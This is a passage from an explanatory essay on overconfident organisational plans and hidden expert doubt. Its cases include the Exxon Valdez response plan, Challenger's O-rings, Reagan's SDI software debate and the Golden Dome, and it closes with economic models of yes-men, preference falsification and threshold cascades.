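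Some of the failure was neglect. Alyeska had unloaded the barge that carried its floating barriers, called booms. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that a loaded barge could have arrived within the planned five hours. There were 4,000 gallons of dispersant on hand, but an effective response needed nearly 500,000. In the 4,000-barrel scenario, crews would have protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours. After the real spill, no major organisation protected it for several days, and local fishermen saved it with booms bought from as far away as Japan.

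Better preparation would have helped, but Clarke doubts that any amount of boom could have contained so much oil. He wrote in 2010 that no response to a spill on open water had ever recovered even 20% of the oil.

Some of Alyeska's managers had doubted the plan for years. In 1984 James Woodle, who ran marine operations at Valdez, wrote to the company's president that "serious doubt exists" that Alyeska could clean up a medium or large spill. He later said he had refused to sign letters assuring the state that the company was ready. In 1988 Theo Polasek, the vice president of operations, wrote in an internal briefing that a fast response to the middle of the sound was "not possible" with existing equipment. Yet Alyeska had told regulators it could clean up a 100,000-barrel spill there in less than 48 hours. These documents appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Alaska Oil Co-op Accused of Plan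 to Ignore Spills* (1991). A congressman who opposed Exxon's legal settlement had released them, and Alyeska called his selection unfair.

Polasek also defended the company publicly, telling a state commission in August 1989 that the scenarios were never "promises" or "guarantees", according to a statement in the Alaska Legislature's files. Alyeska had warned that even a 4,000-barrel spill would foul beaches and need two months of cleaning. He cited federal auditors, who had said that no plan in the country could deal with a spill as big as the Exxon Valdez's and that no area had a better plan than Alyeska's. He added that nobody had ever contained a catastrophic spill by mechanical means alone.

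If that was true, Alyeska's planners had little basis for expecting crews to recover half of a 200,000-barrel spill at sea, even with dispersants and burning. Polasek's briefing also shows that senior managers had received the low estimate before the accident.

### Why regulators approved the plan

Clarke thinks greed explains only part of this, because state and federal officials had approved the plan. The City of Valdez's *Comments Regarding Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's Public Scoping* (2020) describes how they came to approve it. The federal government approved Alyeska's first plan in June 1977, nine days before oil began to flow, although state agencies had called it "inadequate and unacceptable". Oil companies then defeated Alaska's stricter tanker rules in court. New rules in 1981 tightened the criteria for approving plans, but Alyeska had to keep only enough equipment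 to handle the spill "most likely to occur", which its consultants estimated at 1,000 to 2,000 barrels.

State officials still insisted that Alyeska include a 200,000-barrel spill in its 1987 plan. Alyeska objected strongly, then began the scenario by saying that it considered such a spill "highly unlikely". Although the plan described a large spill, the company had to equip itself only for a small one. Clarke sees fantasy documents as products of this sort of conflict, in which regulators, companies, courts, local governments and protest groups all influence the text. The Alaska plan could have come out as it did without anyone setting out to deceive.

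Clarke also describes the regulators as complacent, but some of them knew the plan was weak. After poor drills in 1984 and 1985, state officials concluded that Alyeska's ability to respond had "regressed to a dangerous level". After further drills and negotiation, the state still approved the 1987 plan with conditions. Refusing would have threatened a terminal that handled a quarter of America's domestic oil production, and oil provided 85% of the state government's budget.

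The lack of accidents made approval easier. More than 8,700 shipments had passed through the sound without a serious spill, and *EVOS A Report to the President*, a 1989 federal review, blamed this record for complacency in both industry and government. The record was less reassuring than it looked, because even if each voyage had a 1 in 8,700 chance of disaster, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none in 8,700 voyages.

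Organisations write these plans partly for outsiders, such as legislators and people who live near a terminal or reactor. Clarke and Perrow argue that organisations also use them to justify risky systems to themselves. An engineer who believes another department can clean up a spill has less reason to worry about causing one.

After the disaster, Alaska's governor gave Alyeska 38 days to build a system that could handle a spill of 10 million gallons, or risk having the terminal closed. Alyeska complied. In *How Alaskans reimagined oil spill prevention and response*, published by PWSRCAC, a citizens' council that now monitors the industry, a former BP lawyer recalls that local fishermen wanted ten times as much equipment while the industry wanted to halve it. This plan also came out of conflict, but now a governor was enforcing it and everyone had just seen the old one fail.

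Birkland (2009), in *Disasters, Lessons Learned, and Fantasy Documents*, warns that reports written after disasters are often fantasy documents themselves, produced to show that somebody has "done something". In Alaska, Alyeska went further and acquired real vessels and crews, but its planning was still fallible. When a tanker spilled 8,400 gallons at the terminal in 1994, crews placed the booms too late, and the oil reached a hatchery that computer models had suggested it would miss.

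### Evacuation plans for reactors and nuclear war

The Shoreham nuclear plant stood on Long Island, east of New York City. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, federal regulators required plans for evacuating people living within about ten miles of a plant. Suffolk County, whose police would have directed the traffic, decided in 1983 that no plan could work and refused to take part. The plant's owner, the Long Island Lighting Company, wrote a plan that used its own employees instead.

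Electricity companies have a lot of experience with storms, and Guillén explains that they based their plans for nuclear accidents on methods that had worked in natural disasters. But a reactor accident is different because relief workers may go home to protect their families from radiation, and people outside the official evacuation zone may leave too. During the Three Mile Island accident, Pennsylvania's governor advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but roughly 140,000 people left.

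In 1989 the company agreed to sell Shoreham to New York State for one dollar, and the plant never entered commercial service. Nobody ever had to use the plan, so the conclusion that it would have failed is a strong inference from other emergencies. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote about Shoreham with Clarke, also took a side in the dispute. According to his CV, he advised and testified for the county legislature in 1986 as part of its campaign against the plant.

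Federal officials had an even more ambitious plan for nuclear war. Under a policy called crisis relocation, well over 100 million Americans would have left cities and other likely targets for rural areas in the days before an attack. Supporters claimed that about 80% of the population could survive, and pointed to successful evacuations before hurricanes. Both kinds of evacuation need warning time, open roads and places for people to stay, but nobody can redirect a hurricane towards the places people have fled to, and undamaged regions can send help afterwards. The Soviet Union might also have seen the evacuation of American cities as preparation for a first strike. Like missile defence, crisis relocation could not be rehearsed at full scale. Many local governments refused to cooperate, and federal officials gave up the policy in the mid-1980s.

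The US Postal Service had its own plan for nuclear war, which listed who would replace any managers killed. Guillén describes a congressional hearing at which members asked who would be left to write or read letters.

### Harmless or dangerous?

Guillén's main objection is that Clarke never settles whether fantasy documents do any harm. In parts of the book, organisations act exactly as they would have without the plan. Towards the end, Clarke argues that believing in the plan makes them less vigilant. Guillén suspects the second view is right but wanted better evidence for it. The test is whether somebody skipped a precaution because they trusted the plan or wanted to protect it.

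The Alaskan case is ambiguous. In the early 1980s Alyeska gave the members of its specialist spill team other main duties. Clarke attributes this to the company's confidence in its own safety, but Woodle blamed budget cuts.

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, and oil flowed from BP's well for 87 days. Clarke guessed at the time that BP had assumed its shallow-water methods would work in deep water, though he said he did not have the details. BP's response plan for the region had many signs of a fantasy document. It listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the local wildlife. BP claimed to have enough equipment to recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. Government scientists later estimated that the well leaked at most about 62,000 barrels a day, yet skimmers collected only around 3% of the total.

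The blowout resulted from failures in sealing and testing the well, not from the response plan, but the plan probably made the aftermath worse. With so much recovery capacity on paper, regulators had less reason to ask how BP would cap a well a mile below the surface, and the company had to work that out while the oil was flowing. Regulators might not have asked even without the plan, since they had rarely challenged the industry on such matters.

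Fukushima is much better evidence of harm. Japanese investigators blamed a "safety myth", the belief, promoted by industry and government, that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. TEPCO, the plant's operator, had avoided some precautions partly because it feared contradicting this belief. Under national guidelines from 1990, designers did not need to consider a long loss of electrical power, on the assumption that somebody would soon restore it. After the tsunami, the plant was without power for days. The government's emergency plan relied on a command centre about five kilometres from the reactors. The centre had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and officials had to abandon it.

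The assurances at Fukushima did harm, but the Postal Service's plan probably did not, because nobody would have prepared differently for nuclear war without it.

### The night before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the solid-fuel booster rockets, and hot gas had leaked through. Unlike Alyeska's planners, the engineers responsible had plenty of direct evidence, because they had seen damage to the rings in boosters recovered after earlier flights.

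*System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (Vaughan, 2024) describes the argument on the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company in Utah that made the boosters, were worried about the cold forecast for the morning. In a two-hour teleconference between 34 people at three sites, they recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far, which had also suffered the worst O-ring damage. But the engineers had divided up the charts and sent them without discussing them as a group, and some of the data contradicted the limit they proposed. Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama angrily attacked the analysis.

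Thiokol's team left the call to talk among themselves. Four of the company's managers, without the engineers, reversed the recommendation not to launch. When they rejoined the call, NASA asked if anyone had more to say, and nobody spoke. People at the other sites did not know that Thiokol's engineers still objected, and the engineers did not know that some of those listening agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute.

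The engineers could have made a much stronger case from earlier flights. The presidential commission on the accident found that O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose the dividing line after seeing the results. During the teleconference, people mostly compared the damaged flights with one another, which hid the pattern.

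Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle and its crew. Working engineers gave figures of about 1 in 100, and managers about 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

Challenger was on the programme's 25th mission. The chance of at least one disaster in 25 flights is about 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, and about 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000. But the 24 earlier successes gave NASA very little evidence about which figure was right, because even at 1 in 100 there was a 79% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

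Feynman collected these estimates after the accident, when hindsight may have made the engineers gloomier. But older evidence also supported the engineers. About 1 in 25 of all earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, and Feynman thought careful work might improve this to 1 in 100 but probably not to 1 in 1,000. By the time NASA retired the shuttles in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

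He could not tell whether the managers believed their figure. They might have been reassuring the government to keep their funding, or they might have been sincere, in which case they hardly communicated with their own engineers.

### How damage came to look normal

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who spent years working in the commission's archives, argues that NASA's engineers and managers had gradually come to accept O-ring damage as normal, a process she calls the normalisation of deviance. Many people had concluded instead that the managers knowingly risked seven lives to keep to the schedule.

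Engineers first found unexpected O-ring damage after a flight in 1981. They analysed it, thought they had fixed the cause, and saw no damage on the next flight. When damage returned, they ran more tests, which suggested that the second ring would hold if the first failed. They classed the problem as an "acceptable risk", and each safe return made the next decision to fly easier. By 1985, damage that would have alarmed them in 1981 had become routine. The shuttle was a new kind of vehicle and everyone expected surprises in all its parts, so the O-ring problems did not stand out.

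The pressure to launch is also part of Vaughan's explanation. To win approval for the shuttle, NASA had told Congress that it would almost pay for itself by flying often. NASA would therefore delay a launch only if the data clearly showed a serious threat, and Vaughan thinks people applied this standard out of habit. On the night before the launch, the managers demanded numerical proof, as NASA always did. Their motives also support her explanation, since even a manager who cared only about the schedule would have wanted to avoid an accident. This one grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years.

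Vaughan's critics reply that several people had not accepted the O-ring damage. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's O-ring specialists, warned his superiors in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order". NASA had changed the joint's official classification in 1982 to say that engineers could not rely on the second ring. In 1985 it formally restricted launches because of the O-rings, but a manager then waived the restriction before every flight. Charles Perrow argued in a later edition of *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had mistaken power for culture. He held that managers overruled engineers who understood the danger, and that their shared habits of thought mattered much less.

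Vaughan's theory explains the years before the launch better than the final night. The waivers are consistent with it, because people who sign the same exception before every flight may stop thinking of it as a warning. But on 27 January Thiokol's engineers recognised the danger and recommended against launching. Their managers overruled them, which fits Perrow's account. The engineers also felt they had to prove the launch was unsafe, whereas at earlier reviews they had needed to prove a launch was safe. With so little data on cold weather, that change largely decided the outcome.

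In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry, killing another seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles many times before, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Managers turned down engineers' requests for satellite photographs of the wing. The similarity to Challenger is good evidence for Vaughan's theory, although the evidence isn't fully independent, because she helped the investigators write their report.

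Vaughan has since compared NASA with American air traffic control, which also had years of tight budgets but kept its safety record. When a new radar centre for Boston's airspace opened in 2004 with a badly designed control room, the controllers helped to redesign it. They had a union and a legal right to a say in new technology, so they risked less by disagreeing with managers than Thiokol's engineers did. Controllers can also learn more easily from their work, because they handle standard aircraft all day and soon find out when an arrangement isn't working, whereas NASA had flown only 24 shuttle missions in the nearly five years before the Challenger launch.

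## Missile defence from Star Wars to the Golden Dome

Unlike NASA's engineers, who could examine the shuttle's boosters after each flight, the designers of a shield against nuclear missiles could not learn from real use until a nuclear war. President Ronald Reagan proposed such a shield in March 1983, when he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called Star Wars. Its planners imagined satellites that would spot Soviet missiles as they took off, and layers of weapons in orbit and on the ground that would shoot at them during their flight of about half an hour. Computers would have to direct the battle.

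In 1985 the SDI office appointed a panel of nine or ten computer scientists, each paid $1,000 a day, to advise it on computers for missile defence. One was David Parnas, a professor at the University of Victoria in Canada, who had spent years working on software for military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June, telling the office that "most of the money spent will be wasted" (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that he was the first scientist hired by the office who was known to have quit.

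### Software that nobody could test

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began by explaining why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A small change in the load on a bridge causes a small change in how far it bends, so engineers who test a few loads can trust the results in between. A program can handle a million cases correctly and fail completely on the next one, and a large program has too many cases to test them all. Programmers therefore make software reliable by using it and correcting the mistakes they find. Parnas noted that the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.

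SDI's programmers could not have worked this way. They would have had to program the computers to recognise warheads, but the Soviet Union could keep its warheads and decoys secret and change them on the day of the attack. Only a real attack would test the software realistically, and it would be over before anyone could find and correct a mistake. The attackers would probably also destroy some of the sensors, weapons and communication links, so nobody could know in advance which ones the software could still use.

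Parnas also considered remedies that others had suggested. Researchers could prove mathematically that a program met its specification, but the proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and nobody knew enough about the enemy's weapons to write a specification for SDI. Another suggestion was artificial intelligence. Many such programs of the time imitated the rules that human experts used, but Parnas doubted that any expert could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

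His main conclusion was that a shield's owners could not trust it, because even if it might work perfectly, they would have no way of knowing that beforehand. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986), he argued that a government which did not trust its shield would still have to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate, so nuclear weapons would not be obsolete.

### Research money as a reason for silence

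Parnas said some of his colleagues privately agreed with him. In his 1985 essays he wrote that several people had told him they knew nobody could build the software, but wanted the project to continue because it might pay for good research. In his resignation letter he called SDI a "pot of gold just waiting to be tapped". In an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), he said scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI wasn't real had repeatedly told him "it is good for my laboratory".

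This is Parnas's testimony, and he did not name the people concerned. By 1987 he was also a public opponent of the programme. But he first made the claim when he resigned, long before anyone knew how SDI would turn out, so hindsight is unlikely to explain it.

The scientists he described stayed silent for a different reason than the officials in Thomson's effectiveness trap, who hoped to use their influence later. A laboratory with an SDI contract gets paid whether or not anyone builds the shield, so its director can privately expect the shield to fail and still want Congress to believe it will work.

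Contracts can also make each side overestimate the other's confidence. As a military consultant, Parnas had seen talented professionals take approaches they considered unwise because their customers asked for them, and customers take positions they didn't understand because they thought the contractors believed in them. An official could therefore sincerely defend a plan that neither he nor his contractors had good reason to trust.

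There is a reasonable argument for continuing to fund such research, since work on sensors and computing may be useful even if the shield fails. A scientist could have honestly made this argument to Congress by also saying that the shield might fail. Parnas objected to leaving that out, because Americans were paying for SDI in the hope of getting a shield. He also thought the Defense Department was a poor judge of software research, so good projects would do better with other funders.

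### The panel's answer

Other well-informed people disagreed with Parnas. Commander James Offutt, an official at the SDI office, said it was "probably true" that current ways of writing software would not be reliable enough. But he had asked the panel to look for new methods, and he was convinced that computer simulations would allow realistic testing. Charles Seitz, a panel member from the California Institute of Technology, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced that SDI was feasible or that it was infeasible.

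The panel, under the name Eastport Study Group, delivered its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), that December. It concluded that the software could be built with technologies that could be developed in "the next several years". The members agreed with Parnas that battle management was the hardest part of the whole programme and that nobody could test a complete shield short of a war. They also complained that the contractors they had met treated battle management as an afterthought, worth less than 5% of the total cost.

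The panel proposed making the parts of the shield depend less on one another. It pointed out that the United States had never fired all its nuclear missiles at once either, but trusted them because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 out of 20 tests, planners can expect about 80% of such missiles to hit in a war. The panel wanted a shield made of loosely connected battle groups, so that tests of a few groups would show roughly how the whole would perform. Tight coordination would stop two weapons from firing at the same target, but it improved performance by only about 20% in the cases the panel examined.

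Seitz defended this view against Parnas in a public debate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. *“Star Wars” Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) presents a teaching module for university computing courses based on the debate. In a summary he admits is oversimplified, Bowyer writes that Parnas said nobody could test the system and Seitz replied that they could build it. This is slightly unfair to the panel, whose report did propose a way to test the parts. But separate battle groups can still fail together if they share a mistake. If they all run software that takes a certain decoy for a warhead, that decoy will fool every group, and tests will reveal the problem only if somebody thinks to include it.

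John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied more sharply in an unfinished draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985). He accused the critics of "wishful thinking", saying they were too ready to believe that computer science supported positions they held for non-scientific reasons. He argued that software had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware. He added that software was a small part of the cost of most military programmes, so the government could afford to spend much more on it. McCarthy admitted that these were impressions from reading newspapers, and that nobody could fully judge SDI's software before there was a definite design.

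His accusation does not fit Parnas well, who had worked on weapons for years and said he had no general objection to them. The comparison with space flight is also weak. NASA can correct its software between flights and, as Parnas said in the debate, can postpone a launch up to the last second, but a missile defence would have to work whenever the enemy attacked.

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, largely agreed with Parnas. After almost two years of study, it concluded that the shield would probably "suffer a catastrophic failure" the first time it faced a Soviet attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work*. The office did not rule out a highly effective defence one day, and it reported broad agreement that significant parts of the research were in the national interest.

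That was outside criticism, as was *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, an article in The Scientist by opponents of SDI. It reported that 98% of National Academy of Sciences members in relevant fields thought the shield could not protect the population if the Soviets tried to overwhelm it. This figure shows that doubt was common among scientists, but not that the people running SDI shared it. There is much less evidence from insiders. Besides Parnas, they include Richard Ruquist, an engineer who had been enthusiastic about missile defence for years. He explained in *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (1988) that he had left a major SDI contractor the year before because he had concluded that a defence in space was a terrible mistake.

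### How a smaller goal restores confidence

SDI's supporters could accept much of this criticism and still say the programme would succeed, because its goal had begun to change. In January 1985, five months before Parnas resigned, a White House pamphlet described SDI as research into technologies that might strengthen deterrence. The Eastport panel expected the first version of the shield to stop enough warheads to make Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed, but did not expect it to be "near-perfect". In 2001 Donald Rumsfeld, President George W. Bush's secretary of defense, argued that even a missile defence that did not work properly would make an enemy think twice.

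The table shows how much difference the goal makes, assuming a shield has a 95% chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others. The last column adds a 30% chance that a software fault disables the whole shield.

| Goal | Chance of success if failures are independent | Chance of success with a 30% risk of total failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stop all of 1,000 warheads | Practically zero | Practically zero |
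| Stop all of 5 warheads | 77% | 54% |
| Stop at least 900 of 1,000 warheads | Nearly 100% | 70% |

An official who says that this shield will probably work is wrong about the first goal and right about the other two, although the hardware is the same for all three. Parnas and the panel argued so much about whether parts of the shield would fail together because a common fault limits the chance of reaching even the modest goals, as the last column shows.

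Making an enemy hesitate is easier still. A shield with only a 50% chance of working might deter a Soviet planner, so the Americans would not need to trust the software themselves. This largely answers Parnas's objection, but it gives up what Reagan had promised. If a shield stopped 900 of 1,000 warheads, the other 100 could still destroy most large American cities, and the United States would still need its own missiles to deter an attack.

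Leaders are right to change a goal when they learn that they cannot achieve it. But they mislead the public if they keep using the original promise to ask for money and support. They also need to check whether the smaller benefit is still worth the price, and how the enemy will respond. Parnas expected a missile shield to lead to countermeasures and more nuclear weapons.

Rumsfeld's argument is particularly hard to test because he had already allowed for a shield that did not work. Some of Reagan's defenders later made a similar argument for SDI, crediting it with helping to bring down the Soviet Union by provoking it to respond. Even if they are right, that effect is not evidence that the shield would have stopped missiles.

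The United States never built Reagan's shield, and no country has yet put missile interceptors in orbit. In 1993 President Bill Clinton's administration renamed the SDI office and concentrated on defences against shorter-range missiles. From 2004 the military installed long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, eventually 44, to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. They have hit their targets in a little over half of tests, so the military would fire several at each warhead. Four interceptors with a 55% chance each would have a 96% chance of stopping one warhead if their failures were independent, but firing four would be little better than firing one if they all had the same flaw.

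### The Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new national shield against missiles from "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries", which meant Russia and China as well as North Korea. He soon named it the Golden Dome. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be finished within three years, before he left office, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*.

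A year later the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, put the cost of a shield matching Trump's order at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO described this as "one illustrative approach", not an estimate of the Pentagon's own design, as AP reported in *Trump's Golden Dome estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026). About 70% of the acquisition cost was for 7,800 interceptors in orbit, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. So many are needed because satellites in low orbits keep circling the Earth, which leaves most of them out of range of any one launch site at any moment. The Eastport panel calculated in 1985 that if all the enemy's missiles were launched from one place, only about 2.5% of orbiting weapons with a range of 2,000 kilometres could reach them during launch.

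The CBO wrote that even this system "would not be an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme and puts its cost at $185 billion, replied that the CBO was "not estimating what we're building". He said it had taken the prices of legacy systems, designed to protect small areas overseas, and multiplied them to cover the whole country (Breaking Defense, *CBO’s $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate based on bad data*).

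The estimates differ partly because Guetlein's covers about ten years and the CBO's covers 20. The interceptors in orbit account for more of the gap, because the CBO expects acquiring them to cost $723 billion, nearly four times Guetlein's whole budget. Without them, the CBO's design would still cost about $450 billion over 20 years. Outsiders cannot easily tell whose assumptions are better. The Pentagon refused the CBO's requests for briefings, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), and Guetlein acknowledged releasing little information because of the threat from foreign intelligence.

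Guetlein acknowledged that although engineers had shown each step needed for the interceptors in orbit was possible, he had never put the steps together in one weapon, "nor have I proven it's affordable at scale". He promised not to build the interceptors if they cost too much, which would be a useful commitment if he also set a price limit in advance. But he predicted that the companies would find a way to do it, and insisted that by the summer of 2028 the Pentagon would deliver an "operational" system protecting the entire country.

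On 17 September 2026 he described a narrower role for that system. The first stage, due by 2028, would mostly connect weapons and sensors that the military already has. It would defend against an attack by a "rogue nation", or a surprise strike intended to kill the country's leaders. Newer technologies would follow in a second stage by 2035. El Cronista's *Golden Dome’s first mission by 2028* calls the first stage a much smaller project than the one Trump had ordered. The shield would still cover the whole country, but it would protect against far fewer kinds of attack.

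With this change, Guetlein can be much more confident of meeting the 2028 deadline, and starting with existing equipment is sensible engineering. But a successful first stage would be weak evidence that the Pentagon can stop a large Russian or Chinese attack, even if the Golden Dome is called "operational" in 2028.

The doubts about the Golden Dome described so far come mostly from outside the programme. The CBO had not seen the design, and the Cato Institute, a think tank, opposes the shield politically and wants Congress to stop funding it. Their criticisms may be correct, but they don't show that Guetlein's engineers privately expect the shield to fail. Guetlein is an insider, but he made his admission about affordability in public. These statements are therefore weaker evidence of concealed doubt than Parnas's account of SDI.

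By late 2026 money had become an immediate problem. The Pentagon had requested about $17.5 billion for the coming year, nearly all of it through a separate spending bill that Congress might not pass. In August the head of the programme warned that it would probably end without the extra money, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth*. In November senators proposed $9.4 billion through the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That month Guetlein's deputy, Marcia Holmes, said the programme was moving ahead with the previous year's money, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026).

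The Pentagon was also narrowing down the companies that might build the interceptors. On 1 December The Insider, a Russian news site, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the contest to write the interceptor network's control software because they had done poorly in the first round. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027. To pass the next round, a company must launch an interceptor to a chosen point in space, which is much easier than hitting a missile when the enemy is trying to mislead the interceptor.

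## Economic models of concealed doubt, and how they have been tested

David Parnas thought research money explained why his colleagues kept quiet about missile defence. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out more generally when an expert gains by hiding an opinion. They reduce an organisation to a few people with simple aims, which makes it easier to see which assumption leads experts to stay silent. In several of their models, people express much more confidence than they privately have, even though nobody at the top wants to deceive anyone. Most also assume that people suffer for admitting doubt, and researchers have since tested parts of that assumption.

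### The worker who guesses what the manager thinks

Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) models a worker who gathers information for a manager. The manager wants accurate information, and the worker wants good pay without too much effort. In the set-up, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* describes it, the manager has a rough estimate of some quantity, and the worker can get a better one by working hard. If nobody will learn the true figure, the manager can judge the worker's report only by comparing it with her own estimate, so she pays him more the closer the two are.

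This works well if the worker doesn't know what the manager thinks. Her estimate is probably near the truth, so his best chance of matching it is to work hard and report what he finds. But a hint of her opinion gives him a reason to misreport. Suppose an engineer calculates that a plan has a 20% chance of working, but has heard the manager say it has an 80% chance. If he is sure she meant it, he earns most by reporting 80%. If he considers her remark and his own calculation equally good guides to her real opinion, he reports 50%. She may then take his report as independent support for her optimism, although it partly repeats her own remark.

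The result depends on subjective evaluation, in which a superior's judgement determines pay or promotion. As Prendergast (1999) explained in a later survey, firms rely on such judgements because they can't write every part of a complex job into a contract. When a threat is unprecedented, a manager may have no other way to evaluate staff. Prendergast showed that a firm may do better without performance pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty.

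An easier remedy is for the manager to keep her opinion to herself until she has received the reports. Kennedy did something similar in October 1962 when he stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran studied people who adjust to everyone around them, rather than to one superior as Prendergast's worker does. He uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a view other than one's own because of social pressure. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) applies the idea to subjects from communism to the Indian caste system, and his earlier article *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) provides the mathematics.

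In the model, each citizen decides whether to support the government or the opposition in public, weighing his reputation against his integrity, which is the satisfaction of saying what he believes. Supporting a side does more for his reputation the more supporters it already has. He ignores the effect of his choice on who governs, because one person among millions makes almost no difference. While the opposition looks weak, reputation outweighs integrity for most people, and a government that most of them dislike can seem unshakeable. If a small event then makes the opposition look slightly stronger, the people closest to switching join it, and their example brings in others.

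Such a change can surprise even the people leading it. Sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini, who took power after him, publicly predicted victory but told close associates that the Shah would survive. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) applies the same argument to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Hidden opposition can't fully explain those events, since East Europeans had protested before. In 1989 most of their governments chose not to crush the protests.

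Preference falsification often produces pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group privately reject a view but think most others accept it. In Conversable Economist's *Interview with Cass Sunstein on Abrupt and Unpredictable Social Change* (2019), Sunstein, a legal scholar, gives the example of a former Nazi who, when asked about opposition under Hitler, replied, "How would anybody know?" The man explained that whether people voiced opposition depended on where they were and who was listening.

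Silence may eventually change private opinion as well. A Living Economics summary of Kuran's ideas describes how a belief that people dare not express can disappear once nobody hears the case for it. This may have happened in the Japanese nuclear industry before Fukushima. If so, even an anonymous survey of its engineers might have found less doubt than the evidence justified.

An adviser in a group of ten may well change a president's decision by speaking up, so an adviser who cares about the outcome has a reason to speak that the citizens in Kuran's model lack. The model fits better when an adviser thinks the leader has already decided, as Schlesinger did before the Bay of Pigs.

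### Ten advisers waiting for each other

The number of people who speak up can depend on a single person. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, imagined 100 people in a square, each of whom will join a riot once a certain number of others, called the person's threshold, have joined. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each, the person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window and everyone else follows in turn. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would end after one broken window. The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe the first as a radical mob and the second as respectable citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

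Suppose ten advisers all doubt a plan, but each will object only after a certain number of others have, and these thresholds run from 0 to 9. The adviser with a threshold of 0 objects first, which is enough for the adviser with a threshold of 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the first adviser's threshold is 1 instead of 0, the leader hears no objections, because everyone is waiting for somebody else to start. This happens even though the advisers' private estimates are the same as before and their average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6.

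Leaving one person out of a meeting can have the same effect. Russell Alexander was absent when President Ford asked for objections to the swine flu plan and heard none. Nobody knows whether others would have joined him in objecting, but the silence was poor evidence that everyone agreed. A leader can avoid the problem by asking all the advisers to write down an estimate before the discussion, so that nobody has to go first. Employees can avoid it by signing a joint letter, as staff at AI companies have done.

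Real people are less predictable than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, added a small amount of chance to each person's behaviour. One missing person then made less difference, and groups in which nobody was willing to go first sometimes started anyway. In their formula, when L% of the group have acted, someone waiting for T% to act will do so with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(m(T − L))), where a larger m means less randomness.

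The formula also applies to the ten silent advisers. At m = 0.2, the less random of the two settings that Macy and Evtushenko mainly used, the two advisers who are waiting for one colleague (10% of the group) to speak each have about a 12% chance of speaking anyway. The other eight are each less likely to speak, and the chance that at least one of the ten breaks the silence is about 24%. Over five meetings, it rises to about 75%. A missing objector therefore matters most when there is only one meeting. Officials who doubted the Vietnam War had years of meetings, so they must have had other reasons for staying silent, such as the effectiveness trap.

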